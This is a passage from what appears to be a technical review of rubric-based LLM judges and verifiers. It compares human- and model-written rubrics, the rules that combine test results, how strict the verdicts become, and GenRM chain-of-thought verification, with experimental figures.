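| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

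Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than chance (50%), evidently because of the misleading polish. All seven judges did better when they wrote a rubric, but only DeepSeek-V3.2 gained more than 7 points. Human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points, typically about 27, and helped strong judges nearly as much as weak ones.

The pairs in RubricBench are much harder than ordinary ones, which helps explain why its results differ from those on RewardBench. A good judge without a rubric is right about 90% of the time on RewardBench, so a mediocre rubric mostly does harm. On RubricBench the same judge's accuracy is close to chance, so a mediocre rubric can do little harm.

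A smaller experiment separated the quality of the tests from the skill of whoever applies them. On 100 of the pairs, people chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54%, respectively. Using Gemini's rubrics instead of human ones lowered accuracy by about 30 points, while using Gemini as the grader instead of a person lowered it by only 7 to 9.

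### What model-written tests miss

Zhang and colleagues compared the tests from five rubric-writing methods with the human-written ones. They counted a generated test as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same responses as a human-written test.

| Method | Tests per prompt | Human tests recovered (%) | Generated tests with no human match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3 | 74.1 |
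| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4 | 54.1 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4 | 76.2 |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5 | 72.6 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8 | 68.7 |

CheckEval recovered the most, possibly because its questions start from broad aspects of quality that people choose. The last column gives the invention rate, the share of model-written tests that match none of the annotators' tests. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched tests hallucinations, which is too harsh because they include any sound test that the annotators left out. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated samples of tests for necessity and gave the lowest rating to 18% of the model-written tests and 10% of the human ones. Most of the unmatched tests were probably relevant to the prompt but not decisive.

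Leaving out a decisive test can reverse the verdict. One user asked for Java code to convert SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, in all cases. No short program can do this. The human-written rubric required the response to admit this and state which cases the code would cover. The model-written rubric required the code to handle "all the cases" and to use a particular software library the user had never mentioned. Under that rubric, code that falsely claimed to be complete beat an honest partial solution.

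Generating more tests did not fix this. Going from 4 tests to 32 lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed around 57%. Having the model revise its rubric changed accuracy by a point or less. Adding more human tests did help. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two tests drawn at random from the human rubric, far above its score with 32 generated tests, and 85.3% with eight. Extra tests sampled from a model mostly repeat what it already tends to emphasize, and they can outweigh the few tests that matter.

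### Learning tests from preference data

Sun and colleagues argue that the rubrics models write are weak because they describe good responses in general, whereas a judge needs tests that separate two similar responses. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, learns such tests from about 37,000 response pairs in HelpSteer3, a dataset with human preference labels.

For each pair, a language model sees both responses and proposes tests that the preferred one satisfies better. The method merges duplicates and builds a bank of about 1,000 tests. A judge compares responses a and b on each test i and produces a number zᵢ, which is positive if the test favors a and negative if it favors b. A small neural network looks at the words in the prompt x and assigns each test a relevance αᵢ(x), which is zero for most tests. Each test also has a weight wᵢ that stays the same for all prompts. The method prefers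 response a if

F = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) × wᵢ × zᵢ

is positive. Training adjusts the relevance network and the weights to minimize −log σ(F) on pairs where people preferred a. This is LMUnit's preference loss, with F in place of the difference in scores.

Support Vector Rubrics is named after support vector machines, an older technique that places the boundary between two classes using only the examples closest to it. After each round of training, the method finds the pairs it still gets wrong or barely gets right. For each of these, a model writes a new response that looks plausible but has a real flaw, then proposes tests that would expose the flaw. The method also removes tests that have become redundant or useless. After three rounds, the bank of tests stops changing. For each new prompt, the method then selects six tests without looking at the responses.

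With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy on RubricBench was 59.0% with self-written rubrics, 82.8% with the learned tests and 83.1% with the human rubrics. The learned tests cut the gap to the human rubrics from 24.1 points to 0.3, although the human rubrics were still clearly better on safety. The same bank of tests also worked for four other judges, which scored between 77% and 82%.

The result is impressive, but the method may not have learned to write tests as people do. RubricBench took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared text with the benchmark, but the method could still have learned the preferences of the same annotators. A single learned test per prompt also reached 81.5%, nearly as much as a whole human rubric. The tests the method selected often had little to do with the subject of the prompt. Tests specific to code made up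 only 32 of about 45,700 selections, though nearly a quarter of the benchmark's pairs are about code. The bank's 33 safety tests made up almost a third of selections, though only 7% of the pairs are about safety.

One explanation is that the method learned a few general preferences, such as for responses that stick to the request. These would help on a benchmark where the worse response is often longer or more elaborate. On the 12 categories where self-written rubrics hurt GPT-OSS-120B, the learned tests averaged 87.2%, about the same as no rubric.

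Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Asking the model what makes a response good, instead of what separates the two responses, lowered accuracy on RubricBench from 82.8% to 73.5%. Giving the same six tests equal weight lowered it to 64.3%. Much of the gain therefore came from learning how much weight to give each test, and less from better wording.

### Examples and trial responses

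A developer who lacks preference data can base new tests on ones written for similar prompts. RubricRAG finds the 20 most similar HealthBench queries and shows the model their physician-written rubrics before it writes a new one. In an evaluation on 300 queries, a judge scored a response to each query twice, once with the generated rubric and once with the physicians' rubric. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426 when the model wrote rubrics without examples and 0.545 with RubricRAG.

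Retrieval accounts for only part of that improvement. Rubrics from randomly chosen queries raised the correlation to 0.466, and rubrics from similar queries to 0.495. The rest came from turning off the model's reasoning before it wrote the rubric. Compared with using no examples, RubricRAG reduced the share of physicians' tests that the model missed from 56% to 41%, and the share of its own tests that matched none of theirs from 56% to 42%. It also produced more near-duplicates. For a woman in labor at a rural health post, one generated test rewarded advice to transfer to a hospital and another deducted points for omitting it, so the rubric counted the same advice twice.

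*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), from the company Handshake AI, tries out its tests on sample responses. It first collects responses to each prompt from a strong model (GPT-5.1) and a weak one (Llama-3.1-8B). GPT-5.1 then writes five draft rubrics per prompt, using the strong responses as examples. A test's edge is the share of strong responses that pass it minus the share of weak ones that do. If 80% of the strong responses and 30% of the weak ones pass, the edge is 0.5. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge, checks it against each requirement in the prompt, and adds useful tests from the other drafts. It also has a model write some responses that are deliberately bad and others that aim to satisfy every test in the draft. A reviewer model that hasn't seen the rubric lists the faults in these responses, and any faults the rubric misses become new tests.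 Finally, Rubricon removes tests with an edge below −0.1 and tests that an evasive answer could pass.

On four benchmarks with expert rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues used both the generated rubric and the expert one to rank responses from eight other models, some newer than GPT-5.1. The average rank correlation was 0.359 for a single draft and 0.428 after two rounds of Rubricon, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. But on RubricBench, Rubricon picked the preferred response only 59.8% of the time, and its half-point lead over the next method was well within the margin of error. The 59.8% leaves out pairs with nearly equal scores, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures, but it is far below the 83% to 85% that good judges reach with human rubrics. Part of the problem may be the edge itself. A strong model's responses are usually more polished than a weak model's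 as well as more accurate, so a test that rewards polish can also have a high edge.

Learning from a large set of human preferences nearly closed the gap on RubricBench, at least for pairs like those in the training data. Without such a dataset, the gap is still more than 20 points.

### Clearer wording and its limits

Ambiguous tests are a separate problem, and disagreement among judges can help find them. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), Han and Kim split existing rubrics into separate criteria and had five judges apply them to sample responses. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, using the judges' explanations and the responses they had disagreed about, but no human labels. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other criteria in the same way.

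On a set of news summaries, the rewriting raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Fleiss' kappa that counts a near miss on a scale as partial agreement. Rewriting the control criteria had almost no effect. Agreement with human experts did not detectably change (the difference in rank correlation was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

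An editor who has to guess what a criterion means can lead judges to agree on the wrong reading. Suppose a rubric requires a summary to include "only important information", and five judges disagree about whether background counts. If the editor rewrites the criterion to exclude background, all five will follow it, even if the experts had counted background as important. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear criteria, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what they should mean.

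A test's wording may also influence the verdict, independently of what the response contains. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts from the text of the test alone. The classifier did better than chance on HealthBench's physician-written tests and on a set of tests for research reports, even after corrections for the unequal numbers of passes and failures. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be predictable to some extent, because the text of a test partly shows how hard it is to pass. For example, a test that requires an exact dose is harder to pass than one that requires a polite tone.

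Their other experiments are harder to explain this way. They had a model write one response that satisfied a test and another that violated it, and the judge's verdict differed between the two in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they reversed the meaning of the test and kept the response, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. Some of the reversed tests may have been faulty, since a small model wrote them. The judge was also small and old (Qwen2.5-7B, from 2024), so current judges should do much better.

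Newer judges can still misapply a test with inverted wording. One HealthBench criterion fails any response that asks the user for more information. In a preliminary check by Han and Kim, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a response made up entirely of such questions. Haiku correctly explained that the response should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. Contextual AI advises wording every test so that "yes" is the good answer, which would avoid this problem.

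### Whose preferences do human tests express?

These comparisons all treat human tests or human choices as the standard. A skeptic could object that human rubrics do well on RubricBench because they reflect what annotators happen to like, and that model-written tests are different from the human ones, not worse.

Some features of the benchmark count against this. The rubric writers didn't see the responses while writing, the preference labels came from the earlier datasets, and merging two versions should have removed many personal quirks. But these features don't remove preferences that the two groups share. One prompt asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year", with no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the rate instead of calculating with a guess, but many users would prefer an estimate with a stated assumption.

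Human graders achieved 92% with the human rubrics, which shows that the rubrics are clear and predict the labels. That would also be true if the rubrics and labels reflected the same taste, so this result doesn't settle the matter either.

Sun and colleagues provide some evidence that human rubrics are one workable standard among several. Their learned tests and the human rubrics had almost the same accuracy but led to different choices on 27% of the pairs. Each was right where the other was wrong on about 13% of the pairs, and both were wrong on only 4%. For one request to write a light novel, the human rubric's verdict depended on whether the response named a particular breakfast item. The learned tests also had faults. When a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, they favored a neat list of suggestions over the rewritten text. Because the learned tests also came from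 human preferences, their success can't show that either set measures quality independently of taste.

Experts' tests can also be flawed or unrealistically demanding. Tkachenko and colleagues left out the chemistry section of one professional benchmark because its expert rubrics were vague and inconsistent about numerical precision. In Dhole's study, the physicians' own responses averaged only 0.37 out of 1 under the physicians' rubrics, though a small judge model did the scoring. Researchers could have several independent groups write rubrics for the same prompts and measure how often the choice of group changes the verdict.

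## How test results are combined and how strict the verdict becomes

A rubric needs a rule for combining the answers to its tests. Two developers who use the same tests and the same judge can still disagree about a response that passes nine tests out of ten if their rules differ.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.9 |
| Weighted sum | Near 1 if the failed test has a small weight, much lower if it has a large one |
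| All-must-pass | Fail |
| At most one failure | Pass |
| Holistic reading | Depends on how the judge weighs the failure |

In a holistic reading, the judge sees all the tests at once and gives a single grade or verdict. The other rules apply a formula to separate answers. For a weighted sum, it is

S = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ),

where vᵢ is 1 if the response passes test i and 0 if it fails, and wᵢ is the weight of the test. A plain average gives every test the same weight. To get a verdict from S, developers can set a threshold, as in the grading framework *AsymmetryZero* (2026).

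When test results are summed, a response can make up for failing one test by passing others. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used weights of 1.0 for essential tests, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. With one essential test and four optional ones, a response that passes only the essential test scores 1.0/2.2, or 0.45, while one that fails it but passes the other four scores 1.2/2.2, or 0.55.

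A rubric can prevent this by making some failures decisive. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts related tests into groups. A response gets credit for a group only if it passes every test in it and avoids a named serious failure, such as delaying urgent care. A response can still make up for failing one group by doing well in another.

### How strictness grows with the number of tests

Suppose each of n tests wrongly fails a good response with probability q, independently of the others. All-must-pass accepts the response with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Allowing one failure raises this to

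(1 − q)ⁿ + nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

When q = 0.05, each test looks fine by itself because it judges 95% of good responses correctly. With ten such tests, requiring all of them to pass accepts 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good responses, and allowing one failure accepts about 91%. With twenty tests, the figures fall to 36% and 74%.

Allowing one failure lets more flawed responses through. If only one of the ten tests detects a response's only flaw, the all-must-pass rule rejects the response, but the looser rule accepts it whenever the other nine tests pass, which happens 63% of the time.

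These figures change if the tests tend to fail the same responses. In every row below, each of the ten tests still wrongly fails 5% of good responses.

| How the wrong failures overlap | All-must-pass accepts | At most one failure accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 91% |
| Five pairs of duplicate tests, otherwise independent | 77% | 77% |
| All ten tests fail the same responses | 95% | 95% |
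| No response fails more than one test | 50% | 100% |

Requiring every test to pass is therefore less strict when tests overlap. But overlap can also remove the benefit of allowing one failure, because a response that fails one of two duplicate tests also fails the other.

Tests overlap in practice. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), experts graded reports on five supposedly distinct criteria, and the average rank correlation between criteria was 0.60. Some of this correlation is harmless, since a careful report tends to be good in several ways. But *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) adjusted for overall response quality and still found more redundancy than expected by chance among the most similarly worded tests.

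A judge's overall impression of a response could also influence all of the judge's answers about it, an effect known as halo. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this in essay grading. When people and LLM judges used the same scales, no LLM judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters.

### Choosing the weights

Overlapping tests also distort the combined score. If three of five tests check tone, a plain average gives tone 60% of the score. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this double counting by giving less weight to tests with correlated results. If all the tests vary equally, its formula gives two tests that nearly always agree a weight of about 0.71 each, so together they count as 1.4 tests instead of 2. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy on JudgeBench was 70.0% with equal weights,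 72.4% with weights chosen by a model, and 73.3% with the correlation-based weights. The gain from equal to correlation-based weights is only about 12 of the 350 pairs, but accuracy on a set of 10,200 human preferences rose by a similar amount, from 71.2% to 73.7%.

Other weighting schemes have made even less difference. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the tests and the judge's answers fixed and compared four ways of weighting them. Accuracy changed by less than 2 points with either of two judges. Weights seem to matter more when they come from preference data, as in Support Vector Rubrics. Experts' weights can be poor guides to importance. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared experts' weights with a panel's ratings of how necessary each test was. The average rank correlation was only 0.195, and the correlation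 was negative for 10 of 48 rubrics.

Tests with equal weights can still have unequal influence when the judge gives graded scores. If passing test 1 raises a response's score by 20 points, but passing test 2 or test 3 raises it by only 5 each, a response that passes only test 1 beats one that passes only the other two. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found large differences of this kind in the scores of a small judge, Mistral-7B.

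When Fan and colleagues used the true answers to rescale every test to the same range, the share of response groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling a test that barely separates good responses from bad ones also magnifies its noise. Counting yes/no answers gave only 31.4%, probably because of ties, which this measure counts as errors. Fan and colleagues' own method limits how much any single test can contribute to the difference between two responses.

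### How LMUnit learns its weights

Saad-Falcon and colleagues learned weights for LMUnit's eight global tests from people's choices between pairs of responses. They looked for weights between 0 and 1 that give the preferred response the higher weighted sum of test scores in as many pairs as possible.

A tiny change in the weights usually changes no winners, so accuracy moves in jumps, and methods that follow a smooth slope don't work. Bayesian optimization searches by trial instead. It starts with equal weights, records the accuracy of each set of weights it tries, and uses the results to build a statistical model that predicts how well untried sets would do. It next tries a set with a good predicted chance of beating the best so far. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran 200 trials, which took little compute because they reused LMUnit's existing scores.

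They learned the weights on half of RewardBench and measured accuracy on the other half.

| Tests and weights | All pairs (%) | Hard chat pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight tests, equal weights | 91.0 | 79.9 |
| Eight tests, one learned set of weights | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Eight tests, learned weights for each section | 93.4 | 86.5 |
| One question about helpfulness | 91.6 | 86.0 |

The largest gain was on the hard chat pairs, where equal weights had done worst. Even there, the best weights were only half a point better than the single question about helpfulness.

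Saad-Falcon and colleagues do not expect the weights to suit other settings, because the weights reflect the preferences in one dataset. For example, a test for harmful content could deserve a large weight for questions about weapons and almost none for questions about grammar. The held-out half of RewardBench contains the same kinds of prompts as the other half, so the result doesn't show that the weights would transfer. The best result also requires knowing which RewardBench section a prompt belongs to.

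Query-specific tests differ for every prompt, so they can't have learned weights of this kind. Saad-Falcon and colleagues instead gave each test 80% of the weight of the one before it. Accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.3%, still below the 84.8% from using the first test alone.

### Is the judge strict, or the rubric?

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, found that the tests had much more effect on how many good responses a judge rejected than a different model or a gentler prompt did. They invented 12 cloud-computing environments, each with a list of its settings and two planted security problems. In one, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and the account that holds the folder keeps no access logs. The judge compared reports about each environment with its list of settings.

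The first experiment used 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones. Each flawed report missed a problem, invented one, attributed one to the wrong resource or exaggerated its consequences. One researcher wrote six tests per environment by hand. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote another twelve after seeing only the list of settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then judged the same reports with each rubric, in three formats.

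| Format | Correct passed, hand-written (%) | Correct passed, generated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no tests, all-must-pass | 95.8 | 4.2 |
| All tests in one paragraph, read as a whole | 97.9 | 4.2 |
| Each test scored 1 to 5, all must reach 4 | 95.8 | 8.3 |

Both rubrics caught every flawed report in every format. The share of correct reports that passed changed by only a few percentage points when the judge was changed to Claude Haiku 5.5 or Opus 5.5. With yes/no tests, that share ranged from 95.8% to 100% for the hand-written rubric and from 0% to 4.2% for the generated one.

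The generated rubric was strict because it required things the task had not asked for, such as advice on how to fix each problem. The number of tests mattered much less. Going from two hand-written tests to six raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52% to 100% without failing any more correct ones. With only the first four generated tests, 20.8% of correct reports passed.

Opus was at a disadvantage in the comparison. Its instructions required exactly twelve tests per environment and mentioned "missing controls" as something reports cover, but didn't specify that advice and minor gaps were optional. The person who wrote the other tests already knew which flaws to look for. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a rubric's content matters than that models can't write good rubrics.

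Later experiments used a larger set of 36 correct and 72 flawed reports and a shorter generated rubric, which passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. Opus then revised the rubric after seeing 36 reports labeled pass or fail. The revised rubric passed about 83% of the correct reports and caught no fewer flawed ones.

Changing the rule to allow one failed test also helped, raising the unrevised rubric's pass rate for correct reports from 5.6% to 69.4%. But the same change would badly weaken a good rubric. In the payroll environment, the hand-written tests caught five flawed reports, and four of these failed only one test, so the change would let those four through.

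The choice of judge mattered more when the instructions were vague. When the judges rated reports from 1 to 5 on three general qualities and a pass required top marks, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. With no rubric, all three judges passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed every report that missed a planted problem.

All the judges were Claude models, so judges from other companies might differ more even with precise tests. The experiment was also artificial and small. One correct report out of 24 is about 4 percentage points, although the gap between the two rubrics is far larger.

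### Results with human labels

Asgari and colleagues repeated the experiment on two existing human-labeled datasets. SummEdits contains summaries that people marked as consistent or inconsistent with a conversation. RAGTruth contains answers and summaries that people checked for claims the source documents don't support. For each dataset, Opus wrote ten general tests in order of importance, and Sonnet applied the first three, the first six or all ten.

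| Tests | SummEdits, correct passed (%) | SummEdits, flawed caught (%) | RAGTruth, correct passed (%) | RAGTruth, flawed caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 88.1 |
| 3 | 86.3 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| 6 | 79.5 | 80.8 | 55.6 | 96.2 |
| 10 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 41.2 | 95.0 |

On SummEdits, the extra tests failed some correct summaries but caught a similar number of additional flawed ones. On RAGTruth, going from three tests to ten lowered the share of correct responses that passed by 36 points and raised the share of flawed responses caught by less than 3 points. One of the later tests rejected any inference beyond what the source directly supports, and it failed more than half of the faithful answers to questions. For example, one user asked why Oracle has two chief executives. The answer explained that the founder had stepped down and named the two who replaced him.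 Annotators accepted this answer, but the test failed it for drawing an inference.

Sonnet wrongly failed far fewer faithful responses when it read the same ten tests as one paragraph and gave a single, holistic verdict. It passed 75.0% of them, perhaps because it could excuse one borderline inference in an otherwise good answer. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best overall results from holistic grading when they used rubrics to train models, and found that fixed weights "can be brittle". But a holistic verdict doesn't show which test a response failed.

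### How accuracy hides strictness

Developers often check a judge by planting errors in correct responses. One correct response can supply many flawed versions, so most of the resulting test set may be flawed. If a share p of the set is flawed,

accuracy = p × flawed caught + (1 − p) × correct passed.

On the larger set of security reports, the generated rubric caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. The hand-written rubric caught 83.3% and passed 97.2%. It missed some flawed reports because its writer had not anticipated some of the omissions in the larger set.

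| Share of flawed reports | Generated rubric | Hand-written rubric | Failing every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 90% | 50% |
| 70% | 71% | 87% | 70% |
| 90% | 89% | 85% | 90% |

When 90% of the reports are flawed, the nearly useless generated rubric appears better than the good hand-written one, and rejecting everything appears better still. Reporting the share of correct reports passed and the share of flawed reports caught as separate rates avoids this problem. So does balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, which is 52% for the generated rubric and 90% for the hand-written one on any mix of correct and flawed reports.

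### Finding the tests responsible

To fix an overly strict rubric, a developer needs to know which tests fail good responses and which catch real flaws. Counting failures is misleading because three tests may all catch the same flaw. Asgari and colleagues divide the responsibility among the tests using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a group's result among its members. Each member's share is the average change in the result when it joins, taken over every order in which the members could join.

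This usually takes a lot of computation, but the all-must-pass rule makes it simple. If tests are added to a rubric one at a time in random order, the verdict changes from pass to fail at the first failed test. Each failed test is equally likely to come first, so if a response fails m tests, each of those tests gets a share of 1/m and the rest get zero. A failed test's share counts as credit if the response is flawed and as blame if it is correct.

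Suppose a rubric for answers about a medicine has three tests: whether the answer states the dose (A), mentions interactions with other drugs (B), and recommends seeing a doctor (C).

| Response | Label | Failed tests | Share for each failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | A | 1 credit |
| 2 | Flawed | A, B | 1/2 credit |
| 3 | Flawed | B, C | 1/2 credit |
| 4 | Correct | C | 1 blame |

A has 1.5 credits, B has 1, and C has 0.5 credits and 1 blame. The credits total 3, the number of flawed responses caught, and the blame totals 1, the number of correct responses failed. Removing C would fix the error on response 4 without letting any flawed response through, since B still catches response 3. Removing A would let response 1 through, so A has what Asgari and colleagues call a unique catch. Removing B alone would change no verdict, but removing both B and C would let response 3 through,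 so the developer has to recalculate after each change. A test with no credit may still be valuable, because the labeled examples might not include the flaw it detects.

### When a model revises its own rubric

Asking a model to revise a rubric can make it far too strict. Asgari and colleagues had Opus revise the hand-written security rubric four times, looking for ambiguities, gaps and flaws that no test would catch. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. A second run ended at 11%, Haiku's revisions also ended at 6%, and Sonnet's ended at 64%. The revised rubrics caught more flawed reports, but mainly because they rejected nearly everything. Most of the new requirements were for advice on fixing the problems, which wasn't part of the task. The request to look for gaps probably encouraged such additions, though the share of correct reports that passed still fell to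 72% when the number of tests was kept fixed.

Self-review could also make a rubric too lenient. The rubric that Opus had revised using labeled reports included an open-ended test of whether a report mentioned every other real weakness. In two runs of further review without labels, Opus removed this test from every environment, calling it vague in one note. The rubric had caught 100% of unexpected omissions before these runs, but it caught only 25% after one and 8% after the other. Across all the revisions of the security rubrics, the models deleted 186 tests, of which 78 had a unique catch and only 2 had any blame.

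The same happened with human labels. On RAGTruth, labeled examples raised the share of faithful responses that passed from 42.9% to 71.4%, and one round of self-review lowered it to 46.4%. On SummEdits, one round lowered the share from 78.4% to 54.9%. Every reviser was a Claude model, so the preference for advice on fixing problems may be specific to that family.

Opus's own test cases didn't reveal that its rubric was too strict. Opus wrote sample reports with the verdicts it intended, and the judge agreed with at least 71 of the 72 verdicts in every round, but the rubric passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. The sample reports that Opus meant to pass included the same unnecessary advice that its rubric required.

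Allowing the model only to delete or merge tests did little harm on the security reports and RAGTruth, but on SummEdits it lowered the share of correct summaries passed from 78.4% to 70.6%. Asgari and colleagues also tried checking each change against labeled examples. Their best procedure keeps any test that catches a bad response no other test catches, rejects new tests that fail a correct response, and leaves tests that came from people or labels unchanged. On security environments held out from the labeled examples, it kept 9 of 10 rubrics within 5 points of their original quality, and it preserved the 71.4% on RAGTruth. It recovered only about half of the loss on SummEdits, partly because much of what was learned from the labels was in individual clauses of otherwise unchanged tests, and the procedure protected only whole tests.

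## How a verifier reasons before it scores

A direct verifier such as LMUnit evaluates the response entirely within the step that produces the score. A chain-of-thought verifier writes a rationale first and can use what it has already written at each later step. For example, after working out that a discounted bundle costs $16, it can use that figure to check the total in the response.

Chain-of-thought verification refers only to reasoning that the verifier itself writes, not to checking another model's reasoning. Process reward models score each step of a solution, and they can do so without writing any reasoning. Developers can also show a judge the hidden reasoning that a model produced before its answer, but this doesn't make the judge reason. Whether a judge writes reasoning is independent of whether it sees the other model's. For example, the judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning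 Model* (2026) writes text before its verdict but never sees the hidden reasoning of the model it grades.

### GenRM and the average over rationales

In 2024, the usual trained verifier for mathematics was discriminative, meaning a language model turned into a classifier that outputs the probability that a solution is correct. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a verifier called GenRM to give its verdict in words instead. Its direct version reads a problem x and a solution y, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that it gives to the word "Yes":

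r_direct = p(Yes | x, y).

The chain-of-thought version, GenRM-CoT, first samples a rationale v and then answers the same question:

r_CoT = p(Yes | x, y, v).

Sampling again can produce a different rationale and a different score, so GenRM-CoT averages over K rationales:

r_avg = [p(Yes | x, y, v₁) + … + p(Yes | x, y, v_K)] / K.

Zhang and colleagues normally used K = 32. They call the method majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting votes. Suppose four rationales lead to probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.97 and 0.04, because the third one missed an error that the others found. A verifier that wrote only the third rationale would pass the solution, but the average is 0.26. Averaging also helps separate candidates that single rationales would often leave nearly tied, because the probability of "Yes" tends to be close to 0 or 1 once a rationale has reached a conclusion.

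In one example from the paper, a man called Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He now pays $10 for Netflix, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20% discount for taking both. The discounted pair costs $16, so Tim spends $26 and saves $34. The solution under review misses the word "each" and applies the discount to $10 instead of $20, which gives $8 for the pair and savings of $42.

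A discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. GenRM-CoT checked the solution line by line, calculated that the pair costs $20 before the discount and $16 after it, and marked the $8 as incorrect, giving the solution an average score of 0.0015. The discriminative verifier is not GenRM's own direct version, so the two verifiers differ in how they were built as well as in whether they reason.

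GenRM-CoT is sometimes less decisive. It gave a wrong solution to a problem about tennis balls an average score of 0.33, while the discriminative verifier gave it 0.94. Perhaps a third of GenRM-CoT's rationales missed the error.

### Where the training rationales came from

GenRM-CoT learns to write rationales by imitating examples. For grade-school mathematics, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write the examples. Flawed rationales would get through if the researchers simply asked Gemini to check each solution and kept every rationale that reached the right verdict. The verdict is only "Yes" or "No", so a rationale that misunderstands the solution still has about a 50% chance of reaching the right one.

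Suppose Gemini checks 100 wrong solutions, finds the real error in 40, and guesses on the other 60. About 30 of the guesses will be right. Keeping only the rationales with correct verdicts leaves about 70, and 30 of them (43%) never identify the error. If Gemini found the error in 90 cases, the same filter would keep about 95 rationales, and only about 5 of them would be lucky guesses.

To get better rationales, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini a reference solution, which was another solution to the same problem that reached the right final answer. They then kept only the rationales whose verdict matched that of an automatic answer checker. Because the checker sometimes makes mistakes, they also dropped all the rationales for a solution unless more than half agreed with it. Verifiers trained on rationales written with a reference did significantly better than those trained on rationales written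 without one. Training on several rationales per solution also helped, perhaps because their errors differ and partly cancel.

The reference solution was only an aid for writing the examples, and GenRM-CoT never receives one. But the rationales compare the solution being graded with an "expected answer", so a verifier that imitates them has to work out that answer itself, as GenRM-CoT did when it calculated the $16.

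Even a trained GenRM-CoT can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In one problem, John was twice as old as Jim 20 years ago and is 28 now, so Jim is 24. A wrong solution set up the equation 2x − 20 = 28 and concluded that Jim is 44. GenRM-CoT correctly rejected the solution, but it marked the faulty equation as correct and flagged only the last line.

### What GenRM-CoT added

The headline results compare GenRM-CoT with using no verifier. Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K in a single attempt, and 93.4% when a GenRM-CoT verifier built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chose among 16 of Gemini's solutions. On two other tasks, sorting words alphabetically and joining the last letters of several words, the small model Gemma 2B solved an average of about 5% of problems in a single attempt and 45.3% when GenRM-CoT chose among its answers.

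Any decent verifier would have produced part of these gains. On a harder test of abstract algebra, for instance, the answering model scored 37.9% alone, 50.0% with a discriminative verifier and 53.5% with GenRM-CoT. The discriminative verifier therefore achieved more than three quarters of the improvement seen with GenRM-CoT.

GenRM-CoT beat the other verifiers on GSM8K and on the word tasks, where it nearly matched a perfect verifier. The direct version of GenRM did about as well as the discriminative verifier, or slightly better. So giving the verdict as a word made little difference by itself, and most of the gain came from the rationale.

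Some of that gain may have come from Gemini, because GenRM-CoT learned from rationales written by that more capable model, while the discriminative verifier learned only from labels. But imitation doesn't explain the whole gain, because Gemini itself did worse than the trained Gemma verifiers when it judged the same solutions with 32 rationales each.

Zhang and colleagues also found that learning to solve problems made GenRM better at checking them. They trained it on correct solutions and verification examples together, with the loss

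L = L_verify + λL_solve,

where λ was 1/4 for GSM8K and 1/3 for the word tasks. This improved verification on every task, although a larger share of solutions made it worse.

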